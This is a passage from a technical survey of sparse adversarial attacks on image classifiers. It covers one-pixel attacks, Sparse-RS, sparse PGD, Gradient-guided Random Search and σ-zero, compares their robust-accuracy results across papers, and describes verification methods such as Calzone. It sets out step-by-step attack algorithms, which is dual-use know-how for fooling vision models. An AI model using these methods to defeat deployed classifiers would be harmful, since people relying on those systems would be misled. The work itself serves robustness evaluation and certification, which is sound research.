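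Raising the limit from three pixels to five adds little to the success rate, and on DenseNet and CapsNet the rate falls. The true share of vulnerable images can't fall, because an attack allowed to change five pixels can leave two of them unchanged. Either the samples differed or the search failed to find some successful attacks. The second explanation is plausible because each five-pixel candidate requires 25 numbers, compared with five for one pixel, and the population stayed the same size.

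The five-pixel follow-up, by Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution*, also tries to keep the changes hard to see. It minimises

$$0.25\,P_t + 0.75\,C,$$

where $P_t$ is the probability of the correct class and $C$ measures the total colour change. With the best settings for each network, it flipped 72.29% of the labels on the all-convolutional network, 72.30% on Network in Network and 61.28% on VGG-16. The average change was between 14 and 25 levels per channel on a scale of 0 to 255. The one-pixel attack changed its pixel by 123 to 145 levels on average.

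These success rates are about the same as those for one pixel on the Kaggle images, and the VGG-16 rate is slightly lower. This is probably because the penalty on colour change steers the search away from the strong colours that flip labels most easily. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often changing five pixels can flip a label when the pixels may take any value.

The same attack changed 31.87% of AlexNet's labels in a test on 250 ImageNet validation images. The average colour change was only 2.36 levels, which suggests that many of these images were already very close to the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it. The paper doesn't mention removing misclassified images.

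### Random swaps

Differential evolution has to search for positions and colours across a whole population. Sparse-RS, the black-box attack by Croce and colleagues, works with a single candidate and makes it better one step at a time:

1. It picks $k$ random pixels and sets each to a random extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1.
2. It restores some of these pixels to their original colours and changes the same number of new, randomly chosen pixels instead.
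3. It runs the network on the result and keeps the swap only if the loss falls. For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the label flips or it reaches the query limit, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

The rule in step 3 makes the search much shorter. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calculates this for an idealised image of 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful. Each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, and an attack may change 20 pixels, of which at least ten must be helpful. Choosing 20 pixels at random would succeed at most about once in 70 million tries. Swapping one random pixel at a time and keeping only the improvements takes about 300 steps on average, because the search never discards a helpful pixel once it has found one.

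Croce and colleagues tested the attack on 500 ImageNet validation images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. When it could change up to 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, a standard VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of the images and a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%. These figures include images that the networks got wrong before the attack, but excluding them makes little difference at rates this high. If ResNet-50 had already misclassified a quarter of the images, the attack would have flipped about 94% of the rest. When the attack could change only 50 channel values instead of 50 pixels, the rates were 92.8% for VGG-16 and 88.8% for ResNet-50.

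Far fewer than 50 pixels would probably be enough to flip most of these images. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS flipped every image that VGG-16 had classified correctly, and half of them took at most 25 queries, by which point the search has barely changed its random starting set of pixels.

On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues changed at most 24 pixels per image, and a network trained to resist L2 attacks misclassified 85.7% of the images.

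Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024) designed BruSLeAttack, a later black-box attack that also uses the network's scores, to flip labels with fewer queries. In their conference slides, they report that it outperforms Sparse-RS within 10,000 queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) still called it the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks. That paper tests a defence against BruSLeAttack when the attack may change 10 or 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 or 300 on ImageNet.

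The defence rescales the scores that an attacker sees. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest, so a pixel change that flips the label without the defence also flips it with the defence. Such a defence can lower an attack's success rate without raising the number of pixels needed to flip the label.

### Sparse PGD and sparse-AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack when an attacker may change every pixel a little. It takes a step along the gradient, moves the result back to the nearest permitted image, and repeats. PGD works badly when the attacker may change only $k$ pixels, because the set of chosen pixels can't change gradually.

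Sparse PGD, from *Sparse-PGD* (2024), therefore splits the change into two parts, the colour values and a mask that selects the pixels. During the search, the mask holds a continuous number for every pixel, and the attack changes the $k$ pixels with the highest numbers. Suppose $k=2$ and four pixels have the numbers 1.2, 0.9, −0.3 and 0.4. The attack changes the first two. If a gradient step moves the numbers to 1.1, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8, the fourth pixel replaces the second. The attack alternates between updating the mask and updating the colours, and draws a new mask when progress stalls. Unlike Sparse-RS, it accepts every step, even one that raises the margin.

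Sparse PGD has two versions that compute the gradient differently, and neither is stronger on every network. The ensemble sparse-AutoAttack runs both versions and Sparse-RS, and counts an image as flipped if any of the three succeeds. This can only bring the measured robust accuracy closer to the true value. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as two forward passes, so at 10,000 steps per attack the ensemble can take as much computation as 70,000 forward passes per image.

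### One step of Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which combines the two approaches. Like Sparse-RS, GRS swaps pixels and keeps only improvements, but it uses the gradient to decide which swaps to try.

At any moment, GRS has a set $S$ of $k$ changed pixels, the change $v_j$ made to each of them, and the gradient $g$ at the current altered image. Near the decision boundary, this is the gradient of the margin. While the margin is 0.5 or more, GRS uses the gradient of the logarithm of the correct class's probability instead. One step goes as follows:

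1. **Decide how many pixels to swap.** The number $q$ is a fraction of $k$ that starts at 0.8 and halves at fixed points in the run, but is never less than one pixel. With $k=20$, the first steps swap 16 pixels.
2. **Score the unchanged pixels.** For each pixel $i$ outside the set, with original values $x_{ic}$ in channels $c$, GRS computes how much the best colour should lower the margin, according to the gradient: $$\Phi_i = \sum_c \max\big(-g_{ic}(1-x_{ic}),\; g_{ic}\,x_{ic}\big).$$
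3. **Score the changed pixels.** For each pixel $j$ in the set, it estimates how much the pixel's change currently contributes: $$\kappa_j = -\sum_c g_{jc}\,v_{jc}.$$
4. **Draw the swap.** GRS rescales each group of scores to mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws $q$ pixels to add, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(z/4)$, where $z$ is the rescaled $\Phi$. It draws $q$ pixels to drop in proportion to $\exp(z)$, where $z$ is now the rescaled $-\kappa$, so that pixels contributing little are the most likely to go.
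5. **Set the colours.** In each channel of an added pixel, GRS chooses 1 if the gradient is negative and 0 otherwise. The dropped pixels get their original colours back.
6. **Test the result.** One forward and one backward pass give the new margin and gradient. GRS keeps the swap if the margin is lower than before, and otherwise returns to the old set.

GRS also puts the pixels drawn in step 4 on a list and does not draw them again until the list is cleared. It clears the list when it accepts a swap or when either side has fewer than $q$ pixels left to draw from. Without the list, the attack could keep drawing the same few high-scoring pixels while the gradient stays the same.

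As an invented example for step 2, take a pixel with red 0.2, green 0.5 and blue 0.9, and suppose the gradient in these channels is −3, 1 and 2. Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Lowering green to 0 should reduce it by another 0.5, and lowering blue to 0 by another 1.8. The pixel's score is the total, 4.7. If GRS draws this pixel, it changes the color to pure red.

The divisor in the exponent controls how closely the attack follows its scores. A pixel four standard deviations above the average is 2.7 times as likely as an average pixel to join the set, but a changed pixel with such a score is 55 times as likely as an average one to leave it. The divisors differ because, in the paper's measurements, the gradient was more reliable on many networks for judging changed pixels than unchanged ones.

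GRS stops when the margin falls below zero or after 10,000 steps. It uses at most as much computation per image as 30,000 forward passes, less than half the ensemble's maximum. In 17 of the paper's 18 main tests, robust accuracy under GRS was lower than under the ensemble or within one percentage point of it.

### Robust accuracy under GRS

The CIFAR-10 table gives robust accuracies in percent. A dash marks a budget that the paper didn't test. The results at $k=5$ and $k=10$ for the standard network, and all results at $k=20$, come from GRS itself. The rest come from an earlier variant that has no list of barred pixels, uses the divisor 4 for dropping pixels as well, and spends a quarter of its steps adjusting colours. The two versions were equally strong on CIFAR-10.

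| CIFAR-10 network | k=3 | k=5 | k=8 | k=10 | k=15 | k=20 | k=30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 21.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Trained against L∞ attacks | – | 45.2 | – | 22.5 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Trained against L2 attacks | – | 59.6 | – | 32.1 | 14.3 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Trained against sparse attacks (sAT) | – | 71.2 | – | 57.3 | 45.9 | 34.8 | 19.7 |
| Trained against sparse attacks (sTRADES) | – | – | – | – | – | 58.0 | – |

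With five pixels changed, the standard network misclassifies 94% of the images. In the reimplementation, differential evolution flipped only 63% to 79% with five pixels on the plain convolutional network, Network in Network, ResNet, DenseNet and Wide ResNet. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the older search missed many five-pixel changes that would have worked.

Training against L∞ or L2 attacks helps at small budgets but has almost no effect at 30 pixels. Seven more such networks, tested at $k=20$, had robust accuracies between 3.1% and 11.8%. Only the two networks trained against sparse attacks, using sparse PGD with a budget of 120 pixels, were much more robust. These two use different training formulas, and the one for sTRADES also weighs accuracy on clean images.

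On ImageNet, the paper attacked 1,000 validation images on each of five networks. It allowed at most 20, 50 or 100 pixels to change, which is about 0.04%, 0.1% or 0.2% of the image.

| ImageNet network | k=20 | k=50 | k=100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 17.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Robust ResNet-50, first network | 20.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Robust ResNet-50, second network | 16.9 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
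| Robust XCiT-S12 | 44.6 | 26.4 | 14.5 |

The four robust networks were trained against L∞ attacks. Only XCiT-S12, a vision transformer, clearly resists 20-pixel changes better than the standard ResNet-50. The robust ResNet-18 has lower robust accuracy than the standard network at $k=20$. Its images don't necessarily flip more easily, because robust accuracy also counts images misclassified before the attack as failures, and robust networks usually misclassify more images even without an attack. The paper's tables don't give the accuracies before the attack.

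A longer search can still lower the robust accuracies. When the earlier variant ran for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000, robust accuracy at $k=20$ fell from 58.0% to 55.3% on sTRADES and from 34.2% to 32.1% on sAT. On sTRADES, the shorter search had therefore missed a successful 20-pixel change for at least 2.7% of the images. Results varied less between random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points across three runs on ImageNet at $k=50$.

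### Bracketing a median

Robust accuracies at a few budgets are enough to say roughly how many pixels the middle image needs. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy before the attack and $r(k)$ its robust accuracy at $k$ pixels. Of the images that it classifies correctly, the attack flips the share

$$1 - \frac{r(k)}{a}.$$

If $r(k)$ is at most half of $a$, at least half of these images flip with $k$ pixels or fewer, so their true median is at most $k$. Otherwise, the median the attack found is above $k$, but the true median may be lower.

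For the standard CIFAR-10 network, $r(3)$ is 21.8%. The true median is therefore at most three pixels if the network's accuracy is at least 43.6%, and any ordinary CIFAR-10 network is far more accurate than that.

The table is sometimes enough to bound the median when the accuracy before the attack is missing. The network trained against L∞ attacks still classified 45.2% of the images correctly after a five-pixel attack, so its accuracy before the attack was at least 45.2%. Half of that accuracy is at least 22.6%, and $r(10)$ is 22.5%, so the median is at most ten pixels.

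On the network trained against L2 attacks, 59.6% of images survived changes to five pixels. This is more than half of the accuracy $a$, which can't exceed 100%, so the median under this attack is above five. The median is at most ten if $a$ is at least 64.2%. The same reasoning gives a median between 11 and 20 pixels for sAT and above 20 for sTRADES, for which the table gives no upper limit.

On ImageNet, the true median is at most 20 pixels for the standard ResNet-50 if its accuracy is at least 34.4%, and for the three robust ResNets if theirs is at least 40.6%. For the XCiT, the median under GRS for correctly classified images is higher, between 21 and 50 pixels, if its accuracy is between 52.8% and 89.2%.

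These medians leave out images that were misclassified from the start. If each of those counts as 0 instead, as in the σ-zero results, the median is at most $k$ whenever $r(k)$ is 50% or less. The XCiT's median then drops to 20 pixels or fewer.

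## How far attacks disagree on the same model, and why

Every successful attack gives only an upper bound on the number of pixels that must change, so the lowest count from several attacks on the same network and images is the closest to the true minimum. Attacks with higher counts missed smaller changes, and side-by-side tests show that the gap is often large.

### The spread on single networks

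Croce and colleagues attacked a standard VGG-16 on ImageNet with seven methods that could change up to 50 pixels per image. The share of misclassified images ranged from 30.3% with ADMM to 98.2% with Sparse-RS. ADMM is a black-box attack that first finds any change that flips the label and then tries to shrink it.

Even the 30.3% figure overstates ADMM's success, because about 24 of those percentage points are mistakes the network made without any attack. ADMM flipped only 8.3% of the images that the network had classified correctly, while Sparse-RS flipped 97.6% of them. If ADMM had been the only attack available, this network would have looked almost immune to 50-pixel changes.

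Cinà and colleagues compared minimum-size attacks. The table gives the median number of changed channel values. A dash means they didn't run the attack on that network, and ∞ means it failed on more than half of the images.

| Attack | MNIST, adversarially trained (CNN-DDN) | CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | ImageNet, standard ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 469 | 3,072 | – |
| EAD | 49 | 90 | 460 |
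| PDPGD | 38 | 63 | – |
| FMN | 29 | 26 | 12 |
| VFGA | 27 | 24 | 14 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18 | ∞ | – |
| Brendel–Bethge, given a starting image | 19 | 16 | 7 |
| σ-zero | 16 | 11 | 5 |

All of these attacks use gradients. A median of 3,072 on CIFAR-10 means that SparseFool changed every value in the image.

The spread is just as wide at very small budgets. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested seven attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network, allowing each to change five pixels. Robust accuracy was 6.0% under GRS, 6.8% under Sparse-RS, 8.7% and 18.6% under the two versions of sparse PGD, 23.5% under PGD0, 26.7% under σ-zero, and 61.1% under GreedyPixel. PGD0 is a version of PGD that keeps only the $k$ largest pixel changes after each step. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels only once, by their gradients at the original image.

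### SparseFool's MNIST median: 13 or 469

The same attack can also give very different results in different papers. *SparseFool* reports a median of about 13 changed pixels on MNIST, and Croce and Hein found 12 with their own version of the attack. Cinà and colleagues found 469 on one MNIST network and 463 on another, about 60% of the image.

The counting unit can't explain this gap, because a grey pixel has only one value. Nor can the way failures are counted, since SparseFool flipped more than 90% of the images in all four tests.

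Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the networks. The two low medians are for standard networks and the two high ones for adversarially trained networks. Croce and Hein ran the same SparseFool code on both kinds, with a limit of 15 pixels. Robust accuracy was 41.2% on the standard MNIST network and 96.0% on one trained against L∞ attacks. But the training had only stopped SparseFool from working and had not made the network harder to fool. CornerSearch, also limited to 15 pixels, reduced robust accuracy to 0.0% on the L∞-trained network and 9.2% on the standard one.

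The network's training can't fully explain SparseFool's poor results on CIFAR-10, because Cinà and colleagues also ran it on a standard WideResNet, where it failed on 43% of the images and again had a median of 3,072 channel values. In both the attack's own paper and Croce and Hein's version, SparseFool flipped every image on standard CIFAR-10 networks, with medians of 11 to 13 pixels, or at most 39 channel values. The architectures differ, but a gap this large more likely comes from the implementation or its settings. Cinà and colleagues used the default settings of public implementations, whereas Croce and colleagues tuned SparseFool's $\lambda$ and raised its step limit from 20 to 60 or 100.

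PGD0 is a clearer example of how settings can change an attack's results. When allowed to change 50 pixels per image on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, it left 18.8% of the images correctly classified in Croce and colleagues' tests and 48.2% in those of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. The networks were about equally hard to fool, since Sparse-RS left 4.2% in the first test and 5.3% in the second. The second test gave PGD0 five times as many steps in total, but the steps were 16 times smaller, averaging about 0.003 per channel value instead of 0.05, and the search restarted every 100 steps.

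VFGA's results agree more closely across papers. It changed a median of 11 channel values on a standard CIFAR-10 network both in its own paper, which used a ResNet-18, and in Cinà and colleagues' test of the WideResNet.

### Minimising something other than the count

Like SparseFool, EAD works with the L1 distance instead of the number of changes. Changing five values by 1 and changing 500 values by 0.01 both give an L1 distance of 5, so minimizing this distance alone does not favor changing fewer values. Cinà and colleagues observed that EAD scattered weak changes over the whole picture. On the standard ImageNet network, EAD flipped every label but changed a median of 460 values, compared with five for σ-zero.

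*SparseFool* reports that its solutions are often not the smallest. The L1 solution is more likely to be the best when the image is close to the decision boundary, where the flat approximation is more accurate. The larger counts are a tradeoff for speed. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool was about 270 times faster than the one-pixel attack.

PDPGD approximates the number of changed pixels with functions that match it more closely than the L1 distance does. According to Cinà and colleagues, these functions still don't set the smallest changes exactly to zero, so each of those changes adds to the count.

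### Starting points and short runs

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary towards the original. It fails if it can't find such a starting point. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it succeeded on only 14.7% of the images, most of which the network already misclassified before the attack. When Cinà and colleagues supplied a misclassified image to start from, it flipped every label with a median of 16 changes.

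Supplying the starting image sometimes gives a worse result. On the second MNIST network, CNN-Trades, the median was 18 pixels when the attack found its own starting points and 89 when they were supplied. The attack's path along the boundary depends on where it starts, and some paths end at a much larger change than others.

The number of steps can matter even more. On CNN-Trades, FMN flipped only 14.8% of the images in 100 steps but 99.4% in 1,000, with a median of 24. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, PDPGD's median fell from 2,421 to 63. VFGA stops as soon as the label flips, so its medians barely changed.

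The step limit can also affect which attack looks best. On the CIFAR-10 network that was hardest for σ-zero, Brendel–Bethge with a supplied image had a median of 37 after 100 steps, compared with 43 for σ-zero, but after 1,000 steps the medians were 34 and 32. The two attacks used almost the same number of passes through the network at both limits.

### Channel values and pixels

Some attacks minimise the number of channel values changed, while a test counts pixels. Suppose an image's classification can be flipped by changing six channel values in six pixels, or nine channel values in three pixels. Such an attack will select the first solution. If the test allows five pixels, this counts as a failure, although the second solution would have passed.

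*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested σ-zero by having it minimise the number of changed channel values, then checking whether the result touched at most $k$ pixels. The robust accuracies it reports for σ-zero are still valid upper bounds for changes to at most $k$ pixels, but they are looser than they would be if the attack had minimised the number of changed pixels.

Comparing results under the pixel and channel limits can also reveal missed solutions. Any change to 50 channel values touches at most 50 pixels, so an attack that missed nothing would flip at least as many images under the pixel limit as under the channel limit. With ADMM on VGG-16, 30.3% of the images were misclassified under the pixel limit and 32.6% under the channel limit, so the pixel version must have missed successful changes that the channel version found.

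### Predicting a full-range change from the gradient

A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change well, but a sparse attack often moves a pixel across its whole range, and the slope of the margin may be quite different by the end. Lemma 1 of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* limits the error of the prediction:

$$\left|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle\right| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}.$$

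Here $v$ is the change to pixel $i$, $g_i$ is the gradient at that pixel, and $C$ is the number of channels. The predicted change in the margin is $\langle g_i, v\rangle$, the sum over channels of slope times change, and the true change is $\Delta m$. The constant $\lambda_i$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel's colour changes.

In the proof, the pixel moves gradually from its old colour to its new one. After a fraction $t$ of the way, the gradient has changed by at most $\lambda_i t\|v\|$, where $\|v\|$ is the Euclidean length of the full colour change. The resulting error, summed along the path, is at most $\lambda_i\|v\|^2/2$. Each channel can change by at most 1, so $\|v\|^2$ is at most $C$.

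For example, a grey pixel might have value 0, a gradient of −2 and $\lambda_i = 6$. If the pixel rises by 0.1, the predicted change in the margin is −0.2 and the error is at most 0.03, so the margin must fall. If the pixel rises by 1, the predicted change is −2 but the error can be as large as 3, so the margin could fall by as much as 5 or rise by as much as 1.

The lemma gives only a limit, and the paper measures the quality of the predictions directly instead of estimating $\lambda_i$ for real networks. It stops searches before step 1,000 on images that have not yet flipped, tries every possible one-pixel addition in the colour the gradient recommends, and compares the true change in the margin with the predicted change. It also restores each changed pixel in turn.

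In the table, a correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the predictions tend to be reversed. The removal column compares only rankings. The last column shows how often the gradient picked the best of the eight extreme colours, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance.

| Network | Adding a pixel | Removing a pixel | Best colour |
|---|---|---|---|
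| CIFAR-10, standard | −0.09 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, nine trained against L∞ or L2 attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26–36% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (sAT) | −0.29 | −0.15 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (sTRADES) | −0.13 | −0.14 | 11% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | −0.21 | 0.43 | 21% |
| ImageNet, four trained against L∞ attacks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |

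On every network, the gradient is a poor guide to which pixel to add, and on ImageNet it is close to useless. On the robust ImageNet ResNet-18, the 0.1% of unchanged pixels ranked highest by the gradient should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.020. The gradient is a much better guide to which changed pixels contribute little, at least on ImageNet.

These correlations come from images that hundreds of steps had failed to flip, so the gradient may be more useful on easier images or earlier in the search. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, gradient-guided swaps lowered the margin 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's random swaps before step 100, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000.

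### Why a black-box attack can win

Published white-box attacks do worse than black-box attacks when they rely on misleading gradients. The best possible white-box attack is still at least as strong as the best black-box attack, because an attacker with access to gradients can always ignore them. On Croce and Hein's L∞-trained MNIST network, the two attacks that don't use gradients, CornerSearch and Pointwise, left robust accuracies of 0.0% and 1.6%, while the gradient-based PGD0 and SparseFool left 60.0% and 96.0%.

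Sparse-RS avoids this problem by keeping only swaps that improve the result. The idealised 1,024-pixel image described earlier, where ten of the 20 changed pixels must come from 50 helpful ones, shows how much this rule is worth. If an attack's gradients carry no information and it accepts every step, the chance that any one set of pixels succeeds is at most

$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{7\times 10^{7}}.$$

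If the search keeps only improvements and already has $j$ helpful pixels, a random swap drops an unhelpful pixel with probability $(20-j)/20$ and adds a helpful one with probability $(50-j)/1004$. The expected number of steps is therefore

$$\sum_{j=0}^{9}\frac{20\cdot 1004}{(20-j)(50-j)} \approx 300.$$

The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps and the tenth about 45. The calculation assumes that the effects of pixels add up. Real networks come close to this for single swaps. On all 17 networks tested, the effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 or higher with the sum of its two halves' effects.

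*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also tested the rule on real networks by making GRS accept every swap, which made more difference than changing any other part of GRS. With 50 pixels on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, robust accuracy rose from 3.3% to 27.3%. With 20 pixels on sTRADES, it rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, making GRS a weaker attack than either version of sparse PGD.

A random search also doesn't need to find the very best pixels. Croce and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier whose inputs are 0 or 1. Suppose there are $d$ inputs and the attack is content with any $k$ of the $m$ most useful ones. Sparse-RS, swapping one input at a time, then needs on average fewer than

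$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}$$

queries. With 50,176 inputs, 50 changes and the best 5,000 inputs all good enough, this is about 3,000 queries. Measuring the effect of each input separately would take about 50,000.

Gradients still help an attack where they are informative. On the robust ImageNet vision transformer XCiT-S12, the better version of sparse PGD lowered robust accuracy at 50 pixels to 30.5%, compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS. On CIFAR-10, the removal column of the table predicts well which attack is stronger. Sparse PGD was stronger on the five networks where the correlation was at least 0.36, and Sparse-RS on the seven where it was at most 0.25.

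The results on sTRADES don't fit this explanation. The gradient was no better than chance in any of the single-pixel measurements, and often worse. Yet GRS lowered robust accuracy 3.4 percentage points further than Sparse-RS did, and removing its use of the gradient made it weaker. The paper doesn't explain why.

### Two rankings of the same attacks

Cinà and colleagues conclude that σ-zero beats Sparse-RS and sparse PGD in 17 of 18 comparisons, but *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* places it well behind both on CIFAR-10. The two papers test some of the same ImageNet networks, including XCiT-S12. The table gives the percentage of images that XCiT-S12 misclassified.

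| Attack on XCiT-S12 | Cinà and colleagues, 100 channel values | *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 78.8% | 62.8% |
| Sparse PGD, better version | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 45.9% | 59.7% |

The counting unit is probably the main reason for the different order. With a limit of 50 pixels, sparse PGD and Sparse-RS can change up to 150 channel values. σ-zero benefits little from this because it is designed to change few channel values. Its 62.8% is close to the 65.1% that Cinà and colleagues found with a limit of 50 channel values. The number of steps seems less important, since the order Cinà and colleagues found stayed the same when they ran all the attacks five times as long.

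On CIFAR-10, the length of the run alone can change which attack does better. On the L∞-trained network in the first table, with 24 channel values, σ-zero led Sparse-RS by 77.1% to 72.5% after the shorter run, but Sparse-RS led by 82.9% to 80.9% after a run five times as long. Sparse-RS uses random search, which wastes most of its tries, so it has more to gain from extra time.

The two papers also agree on some points. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that, with 50 pixels on ImageNet, σ-zero was stronger than Sparse-RS on four of five networks and statistically tied with GRS on two. In Cinà and colleagues' own tables, Sparse-RS beat σ-zero by 99.7% to 99.2% on the standard CIFAR-10 network with 24 channel values.

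### Pooling the attacks

Each of these papers ranks its own new attack first or close to it. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, argues that new attacks appear to beat older ones partly because each paper chooses its own networks, settings and number of passes through the network. The benchmark ran more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks under the same conditions. Very few attacks outperformed the rest, and bugs kept many others from finding better solutions or from running at all.

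*AttackBench* also pools the attacks by taking the best solution any of them found for each image. According to Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero came very close to this pooled attack on nine further robust networks and clearly beat the other attacks that minimise the number of changes. The benchmark isn't independent of σ-zero, because three people worked on both. The pool is also limited to solutions found by the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, which leaves out random searches such as Sparse-RS.

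Pooling the results of different attacks shows that even the strongest ones miss images that can be flipped. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 17.6% under the ensemble sparse-AutoAttack and 17.2% under GRS. Out of 1,000 images, GRS flipped 26 that the ensemble had missed, and the ensemble flipped 22 that GRS had missed, so 15.0% survived both. On XCiT-S12 with 50 pixels, robust accuracy was 23.4% under the pooled attacks and 26.4% under GRS alone.

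Some of these misses are bad luck. On the standard CIFAR-10 network with five pixels, an earlier variant of GRS left a robust accuracy of 5.8% after one run and 4.6% after two runs with different random starts, compared with 5.0% for GRS and sparse-AutoAttack together. Two runs also beat a single run of slightly more than their combined length on nine of 13 CIFAR-10 tests, so restarting a search that has settled on a poor set of pixels often works better than continuing it.

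## Proofs and exhaustive checks that a few pixels are not enough

Even if every known attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed. Proving that an image needs more than $k$ changed pixels requires ruling out every way of changing $k$ of them. There are about 2.4×10¹² ways to choose five pixels from the 784 in an MNIST image, and about 2.6×10²¹ ways in a 224×224 ImageNet image. At a billion choices per second, a computer would take about 40 minutes to check the MNIST image and about 84,000 years to check the ImageNet image. That covers only one set of values for each choice, and five greyscale pixels can take about 1.1 trillion combinations of values.

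### Every single-pixel change

It is easy to check every one-pixel change to an MNIST image, because 784 positions and 256 grey levels give only 200,704 combinations. *AESOP* (*Applied Sciences*, 2023) ran this check on all 10,000 test images for three convolutional networks. On a network with an error rate of 0.22%, changing one pixel could flip the label of 2.16% of the images. The other 97.84% need at least two changed pixels.

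The successful changes cluster by position and grey level. In 94.5% of cases the vulnerable pixels formed a horizontal or vertical run of two or more, and in 99% of cases the successful grey levels formed a run of at least five. The two outermost rings of pixels accounted for only 3.9% of the successes. On one network, a coarser search that tried every tenth grey level and skipped the edge of the image found 99.1% of the successes in about a tenth of the time. The paper suggests that a change works once the pixel's value passes some threshold. If so, attacks such as CornerSearch, which try only extreme colours, miss few of the one-pixel changes that work.

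A CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes, roughly 86,000 times as many as an MNIST digit. Exact verifiers check whole ranges of values at once instead of trying each change. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) lists one-pixel results from one such verifier, Calzone, for the first 100 test images of each dataset. A small, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 70 images correctly. No one-pixel change could flip 61 of those, but one pixel was enough to flip the other nine (13%). Five MNIST networks each classified 94 to 99 images correctly, and one pixel could flip between one and five of those.

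The 13% is lower than the 22.6% to 35.2% that Su and colleagues reached with their one-pixel attack on standard networks. Adversarial training may explain the difference, though 70 images is a small sample.

One-pixel flips also cluster by position on CIFAR-10. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) took successful attacks and applied the same change to a different pixel. The label often still flipped when the new pixel was one of the eight neighbours, but very rarely when it was chosen at random. Convolutional layers combine the values of neighbouring pixels, so changing an adjacent pixel affects many of the same units. The experiment used only attacks that a search had already found, so it doesn't show how many images have a one-pixel flip.

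### Raising the lower bound one pixel at a time

Ruan and colleagues extend the exhaustive check to sets of two and three pixels, and tighten an upper and a lower bound together. Their method works in rounds:

1. For every set of $t$ pixels, starting with $t=1$, it tries a grid of values and records the largest drop in the correct class's score.
2. If no set flips the label, the image can withstand any change to $t$ pixels, and the lower bound rises to $t$.
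3. It applies the most damaging changes together, one after another, until the label flips. It then removes the changes that weren't needed. What remains is a successful attack, and so an upper bound.
4. It repeats the process with $t+1$.

The bounds eventually meet, but the number of sets grows so fast that only a few rounds are practical. Ruan and colleagues ran three rounds on MNIST digits shrunk to 14×14 pixels and two on full-size digits. For the small digits, their estimate of how many pixel changes the network could withstand averaged 1.97 after the first round and 2.1 after the third.

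A grid can miss a flip between its points, so the guarantee depends on a limit on how fast the network's scores can change and on a grid fine enough for that limit.

The paper's figure of 2.62 pixels for CIFAR-10 is an upper bound, like the counts from other attacks, and not a proved minimum, because it is the average size of the attacks from step 3 after only the first round. The paper calls the unit pixels, but its definition of distance counts single input values, so the figure may refer to channel values.

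### Proving many sets safe at once

Bound propagation doesn't need a grid. It lets a chosen set of pixels take any values between 0 and 1 and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. These ranges give a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, no values of those pixels can flip the label. A negative bound is inconclusive because the ranges are wider than they need to be.

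If the label stays the same however 34 pixels vary, it also stays the same when any four of them vary. One successful bound on 34 pixels thus deals with 46,376 sets of four. The remaining task is to find a collection of large sets, called blocks, such that every choice of $k$ pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call this a covering design. With seven pixels, labelled A to G, and $k=2$, for example, these seven blocks contain all 21 pairs:

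ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE, CFG

Calzone, published in 2023, verifies an image by bounding the margin for each block. When the bound fails, it covers that block with smaller ones and repeats the check. Once a block is down to $k$ pixels, an exact but slow solver determines whether changing those pixels can flip the classification. Given enough time, Calzone either proves the image safe or finds a change that flips it.

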